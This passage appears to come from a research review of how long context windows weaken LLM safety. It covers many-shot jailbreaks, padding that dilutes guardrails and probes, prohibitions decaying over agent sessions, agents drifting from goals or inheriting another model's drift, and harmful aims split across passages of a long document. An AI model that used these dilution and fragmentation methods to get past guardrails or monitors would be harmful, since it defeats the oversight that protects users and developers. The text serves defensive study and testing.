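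Changing the prompt before the model reads it had mixed results. With 205 examples and questions about deception, the undefended attack succeeded 61% of the time. Placing examples of refusals at the start of the prompt lowered this only to 54%, while adding a written warning before and after the user's text lowered it to 2%. The warning is attractive for a developer who enlarges the context window because it needs no retraining and its second part stays next to the final question however long the prompt becomes. However, the published result covers 205 examples, not thousands, and Anil and colleagues did not establish how much the warning would interfere with ordinary requests.

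Anthropic said that limiting the context window would be the simplest way to prevent the attack entirely, but it did not want to take long inputs away from users. It warned other developers before publication and reported in April 2024 that it had put some mitigations in place.

### Harmful content or sheer length?

In the 2024 experiments, the prompts became longer as the number of harmful examples rose, so either change could have weakened the model. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, tried to separate the two effects using open models from the Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families. They chose 50 clearly harmful questions that models refused when asked directly, and placed up to 128,000 tokens of other material before them. GPT-4o judged the answers, and the researchers ran each test five times with the examples in a different order.

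One comparison filled prompts of the same length with 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful examples. The attack success rate depended mainly on the number of tokens, not the number of examples, and rose sharply near the limit of the context window. The topic of the examples made little difference. Harmless question-answer pairs worked about as well as harmful ones, and better on the Llama models. Ordinary prose, meaningless Latin-like text and a single example repeated hundreds of times also worked, in several cases better than varied harmful examples.

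These results seem to contradict both the 2024 study and the Bayesian theory, which implies that harmless text shouldn't make a model more likely to comply. However, all these comparisons also included an adversarial instruction that gave the model a secret role. When Kim and colleagues used a safe instruction instead, the models largely resisted, though attacks succeeded somewhat more often near the end of the window. The experiment is therefore mostly evidence that length can strengthen a jailbreak already in the prompt, and much weaker evidence that filler alone makes models comply.

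More text also did not always help the attacker. With the adversarial instruction, the success rate first peaked at about 500 to 1,000 tokens, then fell, then rose again near the maximum length. A tester who compared only a short prompt with a medium-length one might conclude that longer inputs make these models safer. The test used only 50 questions, so small differences between the curves are weak evidence.

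Training may explain why harmful examples had so little effect. Kim and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after its instruction training. Harmful examples made the earlier version more vulnerable and harmless ones did not, as the 2024 study would predict. The instruction-trained version resisted harmful examples better but was more vulnerable after harmless ones. Meta had reported fine-tuning this generation of Llama against many-shot attacks. The models may have learned to recognize a long list of harmful answers without becoming more robust to long prompts in general.

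The two studies also obtained their examples differently. Anil and colleagues generated new ones, while Kim and colleagues took theirs from public datasets, which may have been in the models' training data. Kim and colleagues suggest that the novelty of the examples could explain why mixing topics helped the attack only in the earlier study. Both possibilities are worth testing when a developer extends a context window. A set of many-shot prompts should include newly written harmful examples and harmless material of the same length, both with and without a second jailbreak.

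### Later attempts to flatten the curve

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found that fine-tuning can reduce the slope after all. Ackerman and Panickssery trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 conversations, which included many-shot attacks that ended in a proper refusal, ordinary chats and number puzzles. They also tested input sanitization, in which the company running the model removes the special markers that separate user turns from assistant turns. An attacker then has to invent substitutes, so half of the training attacks used invented markers. They believe this is why their training generalized better than earlier attempts.

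When the prompt contained 48 examples of an assistant insulting its user, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated 96% of the original model's answers inappropriate and none of the fine-tuned model's. On one set of harmful questions, fine-tuning reduced the rate from 44% to 2%. Sanitization alone was at least as effective on the harmful questions, with the original model handling 99% to 100% of them appropriately. It was much less effective against the insults, with 73% of the original model's answers still rated inappropriate by Claude and 54% by GPT-4. The small model may have failed to interpret the invented markers, so sanitization could be less effective on a more capable model.

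After fine-tuning, the model refused fewer harmless requests that looked suspicious, and it learned a new task from examples as well as before. In long ordinary conversations, however, the AI judges more often preferred the original model's answers, in one comparison by 53% to 22%.

It is unclear whether this defence would work with a larger window. Ackerman and Panickssery used a window of 8,192 tokens. On one set of harmful questions, the slope became flatter but did not disappear, and they estimate that the fine-tuned model's defence would begin to fail at around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. That is about four times the size of their window, but only about 3% of a million-token window. They expect that training on longer attacks would help if this happened.

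Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, recorded the internal activations of two small open models for the same harmful question as the number of examples grew. They projected these activations onto a plane that separates harmful from harmless requests. With one example, the activations lay on the harmful side. They moved step by step towards the harmless side as examples were added, and were clearly on it after 16. The researchers interpret each example as a small temporary update that pushes the activations in roughly the direction that fine-tuning on the example would. Their derivation supports this comparison but does not prove that the two are equivalent, because it is a first-order approximation that ignores interactions between large updates.

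Their defence adds one example of a refusal after the user's final question. On Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced the success rate on HarmBench from 63.5% to 4.2%. The same refusal was much less effective elsewhere in the prompt, lowering the rate only to 42.5% in the middle and 58.0% at the start. This difference may explain why the refusals that Anil and colleagues placed at the start had so little effect, while their warning, part of which came last, worked well.

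The added refusal took about 0.05 seconds on a prompt with 64 examples and hardly changed how often models refused harmless requests. It kept attack success rates below about 4% on the four models that the researchers tested with up to 256 examples. MUSE, a method that retrains the model, left the rate on Llama at 25.0% and raised refusals on one set of harmless prompts from 9% to 28%. The added refusal is a fixed piece of text, so it is easy to use with a longer context window, but an attacker might learn to write prompts that tell the model to ignore whatever follows the question. Developers should therefore test the defence against people who know about it.

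### How well the attack works on newer models

By 2025, large commercial models were considerably harder to jailbreak in this way. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tried many-shot attacks on OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. The attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time on requests for harmful help. Putting the same requests into the past tense raised the maximum success rate to 25%, though the researchers found many of the reworded cases ambiguous, because a general answer about a past event may not break any rule.

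They also used arithmetic problems, where it is clear whether an attack has succeeded. The examples were meant to make the model give a wrong answer, such as 42 or the correct result plus one, although the instructions told it to ignore that part of the prompt. Longer attacks succeeded more often, but for any given length, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned more. An attack that fails at a high reasoning effort may therefore still succeed at a low one. More reasoning did not clearly help with the ambiguous misuse requests.

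The table shows more recent figures from Chen and colleagues for attack success rates on HarmBench without their defence. Crescendo and X-Teaming are both attacks that take place over several turns, and Crescendo moves gradually towards a harmful request.

| Model | Many-shot | Crescendo | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 77.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.5% | 48.8% | 42.0% |
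| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 46.0% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 57.0% | 36.4% |

The many-shot figures for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro come from prompts with 32 examples. For Llama and Qwen, the paper's table and text give different numbers of examples, so those two rates are best read as the highest in the study. With 256 examples, the attack succeeded 10.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% on DeepSeek-V3, and both rates rose with the number of examples. The published curves begin at 32 examples, so it is unclear how many of these answers the models would have given without any examples.

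A 10% success rate is still serious if an attacker can try repeatedly, but someone attacking GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro would do much better with a conversation of several turns. The Llama result is also a reason to be cautious about developers' claims, since the attack still worked on a model that Meta had reportedly trained to resist it. However, success rates vary so much with the questions, examples and judges that comparing them across studies gives little evidence about progress.

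Classifiers offer further protection against many-shot jailbreaking. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a large test in which people tried to break a Claude model protected by classifiers. None of the successful attacks used many-shot jailbreaking, although it does work on models without classifiers. A developer that relies on classifiers has to make sure they can read all of a longer input.

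Chen and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, so it is unclear whether the attack still works on the leading models of late 2026. Broader tests suggest that the answer will differ between developers. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) searched for universal jailbreaks, defined as those that succeed more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search covered jailbreaks in general and would not count an attack that works 10% of the time, so the results do not establish that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resist prompts containing several thousand harmful examples.

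Newer models are not necessarily more resistant to attacks by example. The security company Adversa AI reports that a related attack, which hides a harmful request in a pattern-completion task with a few examples, succeeded 60% of the time on GPT-5.4 but never on the older GPT-5.

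## Experiments that add harmless text to the input

Longer many-shot prompts also contain more harmful examples, so comparing them with shorter ones doesn't isolate the effect of length. Padding experiments try to isolate that effect by adding harmless text around an unchanged task. Researchers choose the amount, type and position of the added text, then compare the results with those for the unpadded task.

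Good experiments also include harmless tasks of similar difficulty. If a model stops completing harmful tasks when its input is padded, refusal rates alone cannot show whether it has become more cautious or has lost the ability to complete any task.

### Agents with up to 200,000 tokens of padding

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) padded tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark that gives an AI agent a harmful assignment, such as fraud or disinformation, and simulated tools to carry it out. The public test set has 44 tasks in four versions each. They used the easiest version, which has step-by-step instructions and names the first tool to call, so that failures would reflect the padding and not task difficulty. They used a rubric to score the harm of each attempt from 0 to 1, and a language model to judge whether the agent had refused. The agents also attempted harmless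 tasks.

The experiments used four kinds of padding: random tokens, fiction, encyclopedia and textbook passages related to the task, and descriptions of other tasks with a note to ignore them. The padding came either before the task, like a record of earlier work, or after it, like material that a user adds to a request. The table shows the main results, which are for random tokens placed after the task.

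| Model | Context window (tokens) | Refusals of harmful tasks as padding grew | Performance on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million | rose from about 5% to nearly 40% at 200,000 tokens | fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | fell from about 80%, to either 10% or 40% | fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | fell slightly, then jumped near the window's limit | fell by about 10 points |
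| GPT-5 | 400,000 | stayed very high | stable, but tested only to 10,000 tokens |

GPT-4.1-nano's harm score fell partly because the model refused more tasks, which looks like an improvement in safety, and partly because it became less capable. At 200,000 tokens, the score was about a third of what it had been without padding. The share of tasks that the model did not refuse fell from 95% to 60%, which alone would reduce the score to 63% of its original level. If the model's ability also halved, as it did on harmless tasks, the score would fall to about 32%, close to the measured result. The calculation is rough because an agent that refuses midway can still earn partial credit, but it suggests that lost ability reduced the harm score at least as much as the extra refusals did. Hadeliya and colleagues also suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of these refusals.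 At 800,000 tokens the model refused less often than at 200,000, while its performance continued to decline.

The paper reports Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate inconsistently. According to the abstract, the rate fell from about 80% to about 10% at 200,000 tokens, but according to the body it fell by half, which would be to about 40%. On either figure, the drop in refusals did not mean the agent did more harm, because its performance on both harmful and harmless tasks fell sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens. Its score on harmless tasks reached zero at 200,000 tokens, so a study that reported only refusals would have made the agent look much more dangerous at a length where it could not complete even harmless tasks.

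Some agents also refused only after making at least one tool call. These delayed refusals were a small share of the total, but the share grew as the input got longer, especially for Grok 4 Fast. They matter because an agent that has already collected private data may have done some of the harm before it refuses.

This study used at most 44 tasks per condition and at least three runs, so small differences mean little. GPT-4.1-nano judged the refusals of three of the four models, including its own. Three models also ran through an intermediary service, whose filters may have caused some refusals. The large changes are more convincing, but they went in opposite directions in different models, so one model's result does not reliably predict another's.

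### Where the padding goes and what it contains

For GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast, random tokens placed after a harmful task lowered the harm score faster than the same tokens placed before it. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that padding after the task puts the instructions too far from the point where the agent has to act on them. GPT-4.1-nano scored highest on harmful tasks when the padding was fiction, followed by related text, random tokens and descriptions of other tasks. Grok 4 Fast's scores showed no clear order by type of padding.

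Padding can make a model do more harm on simpler requests. In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) added harmless text on the same topic to 80 harmful HarmBench requests. The attack success rate rose from 23.7% to 58.8% on Llama 3.1 8B, from 23.7% to 42.5% on Qwen 2.5 7B and from 23% to 29% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Kim and colleagues had found that filler greatly weakened models only when combined with an adversarial instruction. Shah and colleagues used no secret role of that kind, so their result is stronger evidence that harmless text can weaken refusals by itself, although the way the prompt introduced the text may have contributed. Wolf and colleagues' theory does not predict this effect.

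Unrelated web code had much less effect on Llama than text on the topic. With 20,000 tokens of context, attacks succeeded most often when the request came first. On Llama, both compliance and attack success fell steadily as the request moved towards the end. Qwen refused least when the request was in the middle, but attacks also succeeded least there, probably because the model often overlooked the request. Mistral 7B was an exception to the general pattern, as longer contexts made it refuse less but its attack success rate fell from 58% to 54.5%.

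So text after the request reduced harm in the agent experiment and increased it in this one. The tasks may explain the difference. An AgentHarm task requires several tool calls in the right order, while a HarmBench request needs only one written answer, which a model may still be able to produce when it can no longer follow a longer plan. More capable models could do both kinds of task in longer contexts, and the weaker refusals would then matter more.

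### Neutral padding is hard to make

Researchers disagree about whether length harms performance when the added text contains nothing distracting. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, put up to 30,000 tokens between the information a model needed and the question. Llama 3.1 8B could recite the relevant text exactly for 970 of 1,000 general knowledge problems, yet its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when the padding was only whitespace, and when the researchers masked the padding so that the model could not attend to it. The loss depended on the task. With 30,000 whitespace tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics but nothing when adding three numbers from a list.

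Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, argues that masking filler text is a misleading control. The main task was to find one "secret code" in a long text. Ordinary visible filler barely affected the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which was still 96% to 99% at about 32,000 tokens. Masking the same filler reduced accuracy to between 48% and 54%, probably because the model's training had not included such long gaps between positions. Replacing the filler with statements in the same format as the right one lowered accuracy far more, to between 11% and 21% at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Most of that loss came from statements that gave a different code for the same item.

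At about 4,000 tokens, whitespace also reduced Qwen's accuracy on general knowledge questions, from 59.1% to 36.0%, while ordinary filler reduced it only to 57.5%. Liu's retrieval models had at most 3 billion parameters, and Liu accepts that length may still harm reasoning.

In safety tests, padding with random tokens or whitespace may exaggerate the effect of length. Bland prose may understate the difficulty of real documents, which can contain instructions that compete with the developer's rules. The main refusal rates in *When Refusals Fail* come from tests padded with random tokens, and it is unclear how far they would hold for ordinary documents.

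### How padding hides harmful text from guardrails

A guardrail only has to detect harmful content, not complete a task, so its failures are easier to interpret. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 15 open guardrails, counting the strict and loose settings of two models separately. They embedded a short prompt or response, labelled safe or unsafe, in Wikipedia text to make inputs of 256 to 32,768 words, or up to about 44,000 tokens.

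Recall, the share of unsafe inputs that the guardrails flagged, fell from 76% at the shortest input length to 25% at the longest. The share of safe inputs they passed fell by only 1.3 percentage points on average. WildGuard's recall fell from 86% to 0.1%, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard's fell from 84% to 69%. At the longest length, four guardrails gave verdicts in an unreadable format on 6.5% to 39.7% of inputs, and the researchers counted these as errors.

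To separate the effect of length from that of dilution, Chen, Wu and Hu also filled whole inputs with copies of the unsafe passage. These inputs grew just as long, but the share of unsafe text stayed the same. Recall fell only from 85% to 68%, a loss of 18 points instead of 51. Length may therefore explain about a third of the original decline, and the shrinking share of unsafe text may explain most of the rest. This split is approximate, because copying a passage hundreds of times also gives the guardrail more chances to detect it and produces a text unlike any real document.

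Attention measurements on six guardrails support this explanation. The researchers measured how much attention the final token, from which the guardrail produces its verdict, gave to the unsafe passage. This attention fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 between the shortest and longest inputs, while input length grew 128-fold, so these models did not spread their attention evenly. In the inputs made of copies, attention to unsafe text rose. The guardrails' scores for "unsafe" relative to "safe" fell as attention fell, and the two remained correlated after the researchers controlled for length.

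Two interventions tested whether the link is causal. The first, on inputs of 8,192 words or more, masked everything except the unsafe passage and the guardrail's own template, which raised recall from 47.8% to 70.2%. Leaving only an equal amount of harmless filler visible instead lowered recall to 24.0%, so shortening the text alone did not explain the gain. The guardrails were evidently also raising some false alarms, since no unsafe text was visible in that test. In the second intervention, the researchers multiplied attention to the unsafe passage by eight in the 5% of heads that most consistently picked it out. Recall rose by 6.4 points, while the same change in random heads had no benefit. Attention in those heads therefore matters, but restoring it recovers only a small part of the lost recall.

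Position again made a large difference, especially in long prompts. Recall was 31 points higher when the unsafe passage was at the beginning or end of a 16,384-word prompt than when it was further inside, compared with 7 points higher in a 256-word prompt. Filler on a similar topic raised recall by 2 to 4 points over random filler, but in Shah and colleagues' experiment, on-topic text was more effective at weakening a model's refusals. The hardest filler for a model may therefore not be the hardest for its guardrail, so a product that uses both needs tests with each kind of filler. Six guardrails also lost 33 to 41 points of recall when the filler was conversations, computer code or Chinese text instead of Wikipedia text.

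### Checking a long input in pieces

Chunked detection is a simple response to dilution. The system divides the input into pieces of 64 to 512 words, runs the guardrail on each one and flags the whole input if any piece looks unsafe. A harmful passage then makes up a large share of at least one piece, however long the document is.

The disadvantage is that every piece is another opportunity for a false alarm. If each harmless piece has a probability f of triggering one, and the pieces are independent, the probability for N pieces is

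1 − (1 − f)^N.

If each 512-word piece has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm (f = 0.1%), an input of 32,768 words, or 64 pieces, has a 6% chance of at least one. A million-token input, or about 1,465 pieces, has a 77% chance. In Chen, Wu and Hu's experiment, the false alarm rate for 32,768-word inputs was 35% with 512-word pieces and 75% with 64-word pieces. The rate could be higher for ordinary documents, because the researchers had removed any Wikipedia text that a set of guardrails flagged.

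The recommended version first runs the guardrail on the whole input. If the verdict is "safe" and earlier tests showed that splitting helps for that guardrail and input length, it then checks the input in pieces of the size that worked best. On inputs not used to choose the piece sizes, the average F1 score for unsafe content, which combines recall and precision, rose from 65 to 82, but false alarms also rose from 17% to 29%. The guardrail had to process 1.44 times as many tokens for the shortest inputs and 2.94 times as many for the longest. An alternative that sharpens attention in selected heads needed at most 1.76 times as much processing and raised false alarms only to 22%, but its F1 score was lower, at 76, and it requires access to the guardrail's weights. Checking pieces separately also cannot detect a request that is harmful only when the reader combines distant parts of the document.

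Google DeepMind encountered the same problem with much longer inputs. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on requests padded with code to nearly a million tokens. For comparison, they asked ordinary Gemini models to classify the prompts.

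| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Probe that uses the highest-scoring window of 10 tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| 20-head probe that uses each head's highest-scoring token | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |

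The first two probes would have passed a test with short prompts. The averaging probe fails because a few suspicious tokens hardly change an average over a million. Taking the highest score from any short window avoids this, much as chunked detection does, but the last row shows that a detector can overreact badly when single tokens decide the result. Training an attention probe directly on long inputs also worked, reducing missed attacks to 1.3%, but it took 22 times as much computation as training on short ones. The selected windowed probe needs little extra computation because the main model has already computed the activations. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini. Long inputs can therefore be monitored despite dilution, at least when the harmful request is still in one place.

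### Prohibitions in long agent sessions

Developers often give an agent standing rules in a system prompt, the instructions at the start of a session. Dilution could weaken these rules as the session grows. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested whether compliance with prohibitions declines faster than compliance with positive instructions. Twelve models investigated a simulated software failure, and after 5 to 25 turns the user asked for a detailed report. The paper describes the rules as system-prompt rules, but in this experiment the agents read them in a policy file on the second turn. All eight rules concerned formatting or wording, so that a program could check them exactly.

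The table gives the percentage of reports that followed each rule, in sessions without extra padding.

| Rule | Mistral Large 3, turn 5 | Mistral Large 3, turn 25 | Qwen 3.5, turn 5 | Qwen 3.5, turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never use bullet points | 73 | 20 | 60 | 10 |
| Never use code blocks | 100 | 53 | 100 | 93 |
| Never use headers | 100 | 87 | 100 | 100 |
| Never use the first person | 100 | 97 | 100 | 93 |
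| Never use "however" | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Include the incident number | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Begin with a status label | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| End with an audit marker | 100 | 100 | 47 | 33 |

Mistral's compliance with the ban on bullet points had already fallen to 33% by turn 16. But the paper's title is broader than these results. Compliance declined mainly for one prohibition, and in Mistral for a second, but stayed high for most of the others. Qwen also often broke a positive instruction. Gamage recorded results for individual rules in only two other models. Nemotron's results were erratic, and Gemma 4 followed every rule in every session without padding.

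The sessions do show how a monitor could be misled. Mistral kept including the incident number in reports that broke the ban on bullet points, so a company that checked only for required text would have missed the violations. The experiment cannot distinguish between two explanations for why the ban failed. Gamage favours attention dilution, but the agent may also have copied its own earlier answers. Each correct answer adds another example of the incident number to the history, but obeying the ban adds no visible example. Once the agent breaks the ban, the history contains bullet points to imitate.

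Gamage also added descriptions of 20 cloud computing tools (about 10,000 tokens) to test whether extra text would cause more failures. Gamage ran a control with neutral descriptions of roughly the same length, but only on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. The control reproduced 38% of the increase in failures for Gemini and none of it for Llama, so the content of the added text seems to have mattered more than its length. However, there are no separate records for each rule in these two models, and the control cannot explain what happened in Mistral or Qwen.

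Gamage did not test rules such as "never reveal a password", which may be much more robust than a rule about bullet points because safety training may reinforce them. Gamage recommends repeating prohibitions before they lose effect, for example at least every 10 turns for Mistral, but did not measure how well this works.

Other work suggests that the problem extends beyond one software scenario. *SEQUOR* (2026) simulated 1,400 conversations of 50 turns, with rules taken from real conversations, and found that models followed the rules less accurately as the conversations lengthened. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) includes a control in which the user writes only "Continue", to separate the effect of more turns from the effect of pressure by the user. It also asks models to restate the rules, to identify when a model breaks a rule it can still recall.

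### What padding leaves out of a real session

Padding an input with harmless text can show that a model or guardrail fails when nothing else has changed. This is useful for testing a document reader or a guardrail, where much of a real input may be irrelevant. In a long agent session, however, most of the context consists of the agent's own decisions, tool results and the user's reactions, all of which can influence what the agent does next.

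Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, tested whether agents in a simulated investment fund would keep to a goal, such as maximizing profits, when messages from staff and investors pushed them towards a conflicting one. Every model drifted to some extent, although the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, followed its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. When the researchers replaced the real history with meaningless filler of the same length, distance from the original instruction was not a significant factor in the drift. The agents seemed instead to continue patterns in their earlier behaviour, which the filler did not contain.

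In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models. Over 30 steps of pressure, only the older GPT-4o-mini drifted from its goal beyond minor fluctuations. The researchers then let the newer models take over a session in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the same pressure in the first test, mostly continued the drift. The reasoning version of Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually recognized the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

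These experiments used at most 20 runs per condition, and the results varied considerably with the setting and the wording of the goal. Even so, they reveal a gap in padding tests, because an agent that ignores 200,000 tokens of fiction may still be misled by a much shorter record of mistakes, whether its own or those of a cheaper model that did the earlier part of the job.

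## Experiments in which the harmful content lies in a long document

Users usually ask about the documents they upload, whereas padding added to a chat request or an agent's task is unrelated to what the user wants. The harm may lie in the document, in the question about it, or only in several passages combined. Experiments with such documents are closer to how people use long context windows, and they reveal failures that short, explicit test prompts miss.

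### Two benchmarks called LongSafety

In *LongSafety*, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on 1,543 cases, each combining a long text with an open-ended task. The cases cover seven categories of safety issue and six kinds of task. Most models gave safe answers less than 55% of the time. Models that did well on short prompts did not necessarily do well on these cases, so a good short-context score is weak evidence of long-context safety. Answers were less safe when the input was longer or the text was relevant to the request. Shah and colleagues also found on-topic text more harmful in their padding experiment.

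The texts in *LongSafety* are realistic but short by the standards of 2026. Collectors had to find English sources of more than 3,000 words, such as encyclopedia entries, research papers and news articles, and could join several only if they belonged together. The texts average 5,424 words, or roughly 7,200 tokens, so about 127 of them would fit in the 922,000 input tokens that OpenAI allows for GPT-6 Astra. The benchmark therefore shows how models handle a document of perhaps 10 to 20 pages, and they could behave quite differently at hundreds of thousands of tokens.

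An earlier paper with the same main title, *LongSafety* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), used longer inputs. Its roughly 1,000 multiple-choice questions average 41,900 tokens. Typically, each offers one safe answer and three that reflect different failures: misunderstanding the task, missing the relevant information, and noticing the danger but responding unsafely anyway. This allows separate scores for noticing harm and for responding safely. However, choosing a safe answer from a list is probably easier than writing one. The researchers also cut the middle out of any input above 32,000 tokens, which may have removed the harmful passage from some questions.

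Training experiments by Huang and colleagues help explain why short-context scores predict so little. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on a mixture of general long-document tasks and short safety examples improved safety on long inputs less than training on long safety examples did. The content of the examples might have caused the difference, so they also tested a version of their own training set with the same questions and answers but without the long documents. It too did worse than the full set. Safety training on short prompts seems to carry over only partly to long ones, at least in small open models.

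### The same aim, stated outright or spread over several passages

Neither benchmark isolates why a document makes a model less safe. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, kept the harmful aim the same and changed only how the text conveyed it. They took 100 requests from AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, and prepared four versions of each:

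- Explicit: one passage states the whole request.
- Two passages: each supplies a different part of the request.
- Three passages: each depends on the one before it.
- Four passages: the model also has to infer a link that none of them states.

Every prompt ended with the same neutral question about the inserted passages. The researchers supplied the passages either alone (the "0 tokens" condition) or scattered at random through 16,000 or 64,000 tokens of book text. A separate model checked the 300 sets in which the aim was only implied. It found no single passage that contained a whole request, and in 295 of the sets it judged that the passages together implied the original request.

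An automated judge rated each answer from 1 to 5. The safety score is the percentage of answers rated below 5, so refusals, partial answers and failures to understand the task all count as safe. When the text stated the aim, the average score across 15 models fell only from about 100% to 94.5% as the input grew to 64,000 tokens. When the models had to infer the aim, the average was 55.6% without any added text, 43.2% at 16,000 tokens and 41.9% at 64,000.

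The table gives each model's safety score in percent. The scores for inferred aims are averages over the three versions.

| Model | Explicit, 64,000 tokens | Inferred, 0 tokens | Inferred, 16,000 tokens | Inferred, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 85 | 71 | 78 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 75 | 74 | 71 |
| GPT-5.1 | 100 | 72 | 50 | 61 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 100 | 44 | 64 | 60 |
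| MiniMax-M2 | 100 | 75 | 53 | 54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 81 | 60 | 52 |
| GPT-oss-20b | 99 | 89 | 67 | 48 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 99 | 58 | 45 | 45 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 98 | 91 | 58 | 40 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97 | 33 | 27 | 34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92 | 36 | 22 | 26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91 | 8 | 19 | 22 |
| GPT-4.1 | 91 | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96 | 35 | 15 | 15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55 | 27 | 5 | 6 |

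All 15 models scored 100% on short, explicit requests, so a conventional test could not have distinguished GPT-5.2 from Gemini 3 Flash. Even a short test in which the models had to infer the user's aim would have been a poor guide to their ranking on long documents. GPT-oss-120b was the safest model without added text but ranked ninth at 64,000 tokens.

The average combines very different results from individual models. The two GPT-oss models account for 45% of the total decline on inferred aims, and without them the average would fall only from 50% to 42%. Between 16,000 and 64,000 tokens, seven models became less safe, seven became safer and one stayed the same. Extrapolating the average decline to a million tokens would therefore be a mistake. Some models may get much worse at that length, but these data do not show which.

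The general pattern held when Fu and colleagues tested three of the models on all 520 AdvBench requests instead of 100. The average score for inferred aims fell from 81% to 47%, while the average for explicit ones stayed above 97%. The size of the effect varied more. GPT-oss-120b's score fell from 94% to 69% on 100 HarmBench requests, and from 91% to 40% on AdvBench. Scores for inferred aims also varied by type of harm, from 33% for cybercrime to 62% for harassment and bullying, averaged over all models and lengths.

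### Whether the models could put the pieces together

A high safety score may mean that a model recognized the harm, or merely that it failed to combine the passages. To distinguish the two, the researchers replaced each harmful aim with a harmless one from the same field, split it up in the same way, and measured how often three models reconstructed it correctly.

| Model, at 64,000 tokens | Harmless aims reconstructed | Safety score for inferred harmful aims |
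|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20b | 95–100% | 40–53% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 95–100% | 37–44% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95–100% | 2–14% |

The ranges cover the three ways of splitting the aim. In the four-passage version, for example, GPT-oss-20b reconstructed 100% of the harmless aims but had a safety score of only 40%. Confusion therefore probably explains few of these models' safe answers. The models could work out what the harmful passages implied, although the control does not prove that they did so in each case. All the accuracies are multiples of 5%, which suggests that each condition had only about 20 harmless tasks.

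When a single passage stated a harmless aim, GPT-oss-20b also reproduced that aim 75% of the time at 64,000 tokens, compared with 95% without added text. Its near-perfect safety on explicit requests may therefore come partly from overlooking the passage. This can only be a small part of the explanation, because the model gave a fully harmful answer to just one of the 100 explicit requests at that length.

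The control leaves out the models that became safer with length, for which it matters most. Qwen3-Next's score on inferred aims rose from 44% to 60%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 8% to 22%. The long text may have made them more cautious, or it may have made them worse at connecting the passages, much as padding made Grok 4 Fast less capable. In the second case, a successor that connects them better could be less safe on the same prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash also started so low that its score had little room to fall.

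The explicit and inferred conditions also differ in how much dangerous detail the model must supply. The explicit passage states only a request, so the model must supply the details itself to give a harmful answer. The inferred versions split up material for an answer, and the instructions for writing them allowed specific technical details, so a model could earn the worst score largely by organizing and expanding on what the attacker had provided. Some of the gap between 94.5% and 41.9% may reflect a greater willingness to summarize a supplied text, which gives an attacker less new help than an original answer would. This complicates the comparison between explicit and inferred aims, but not the comparison between lengths, because the passages stayed the same as the input grew.

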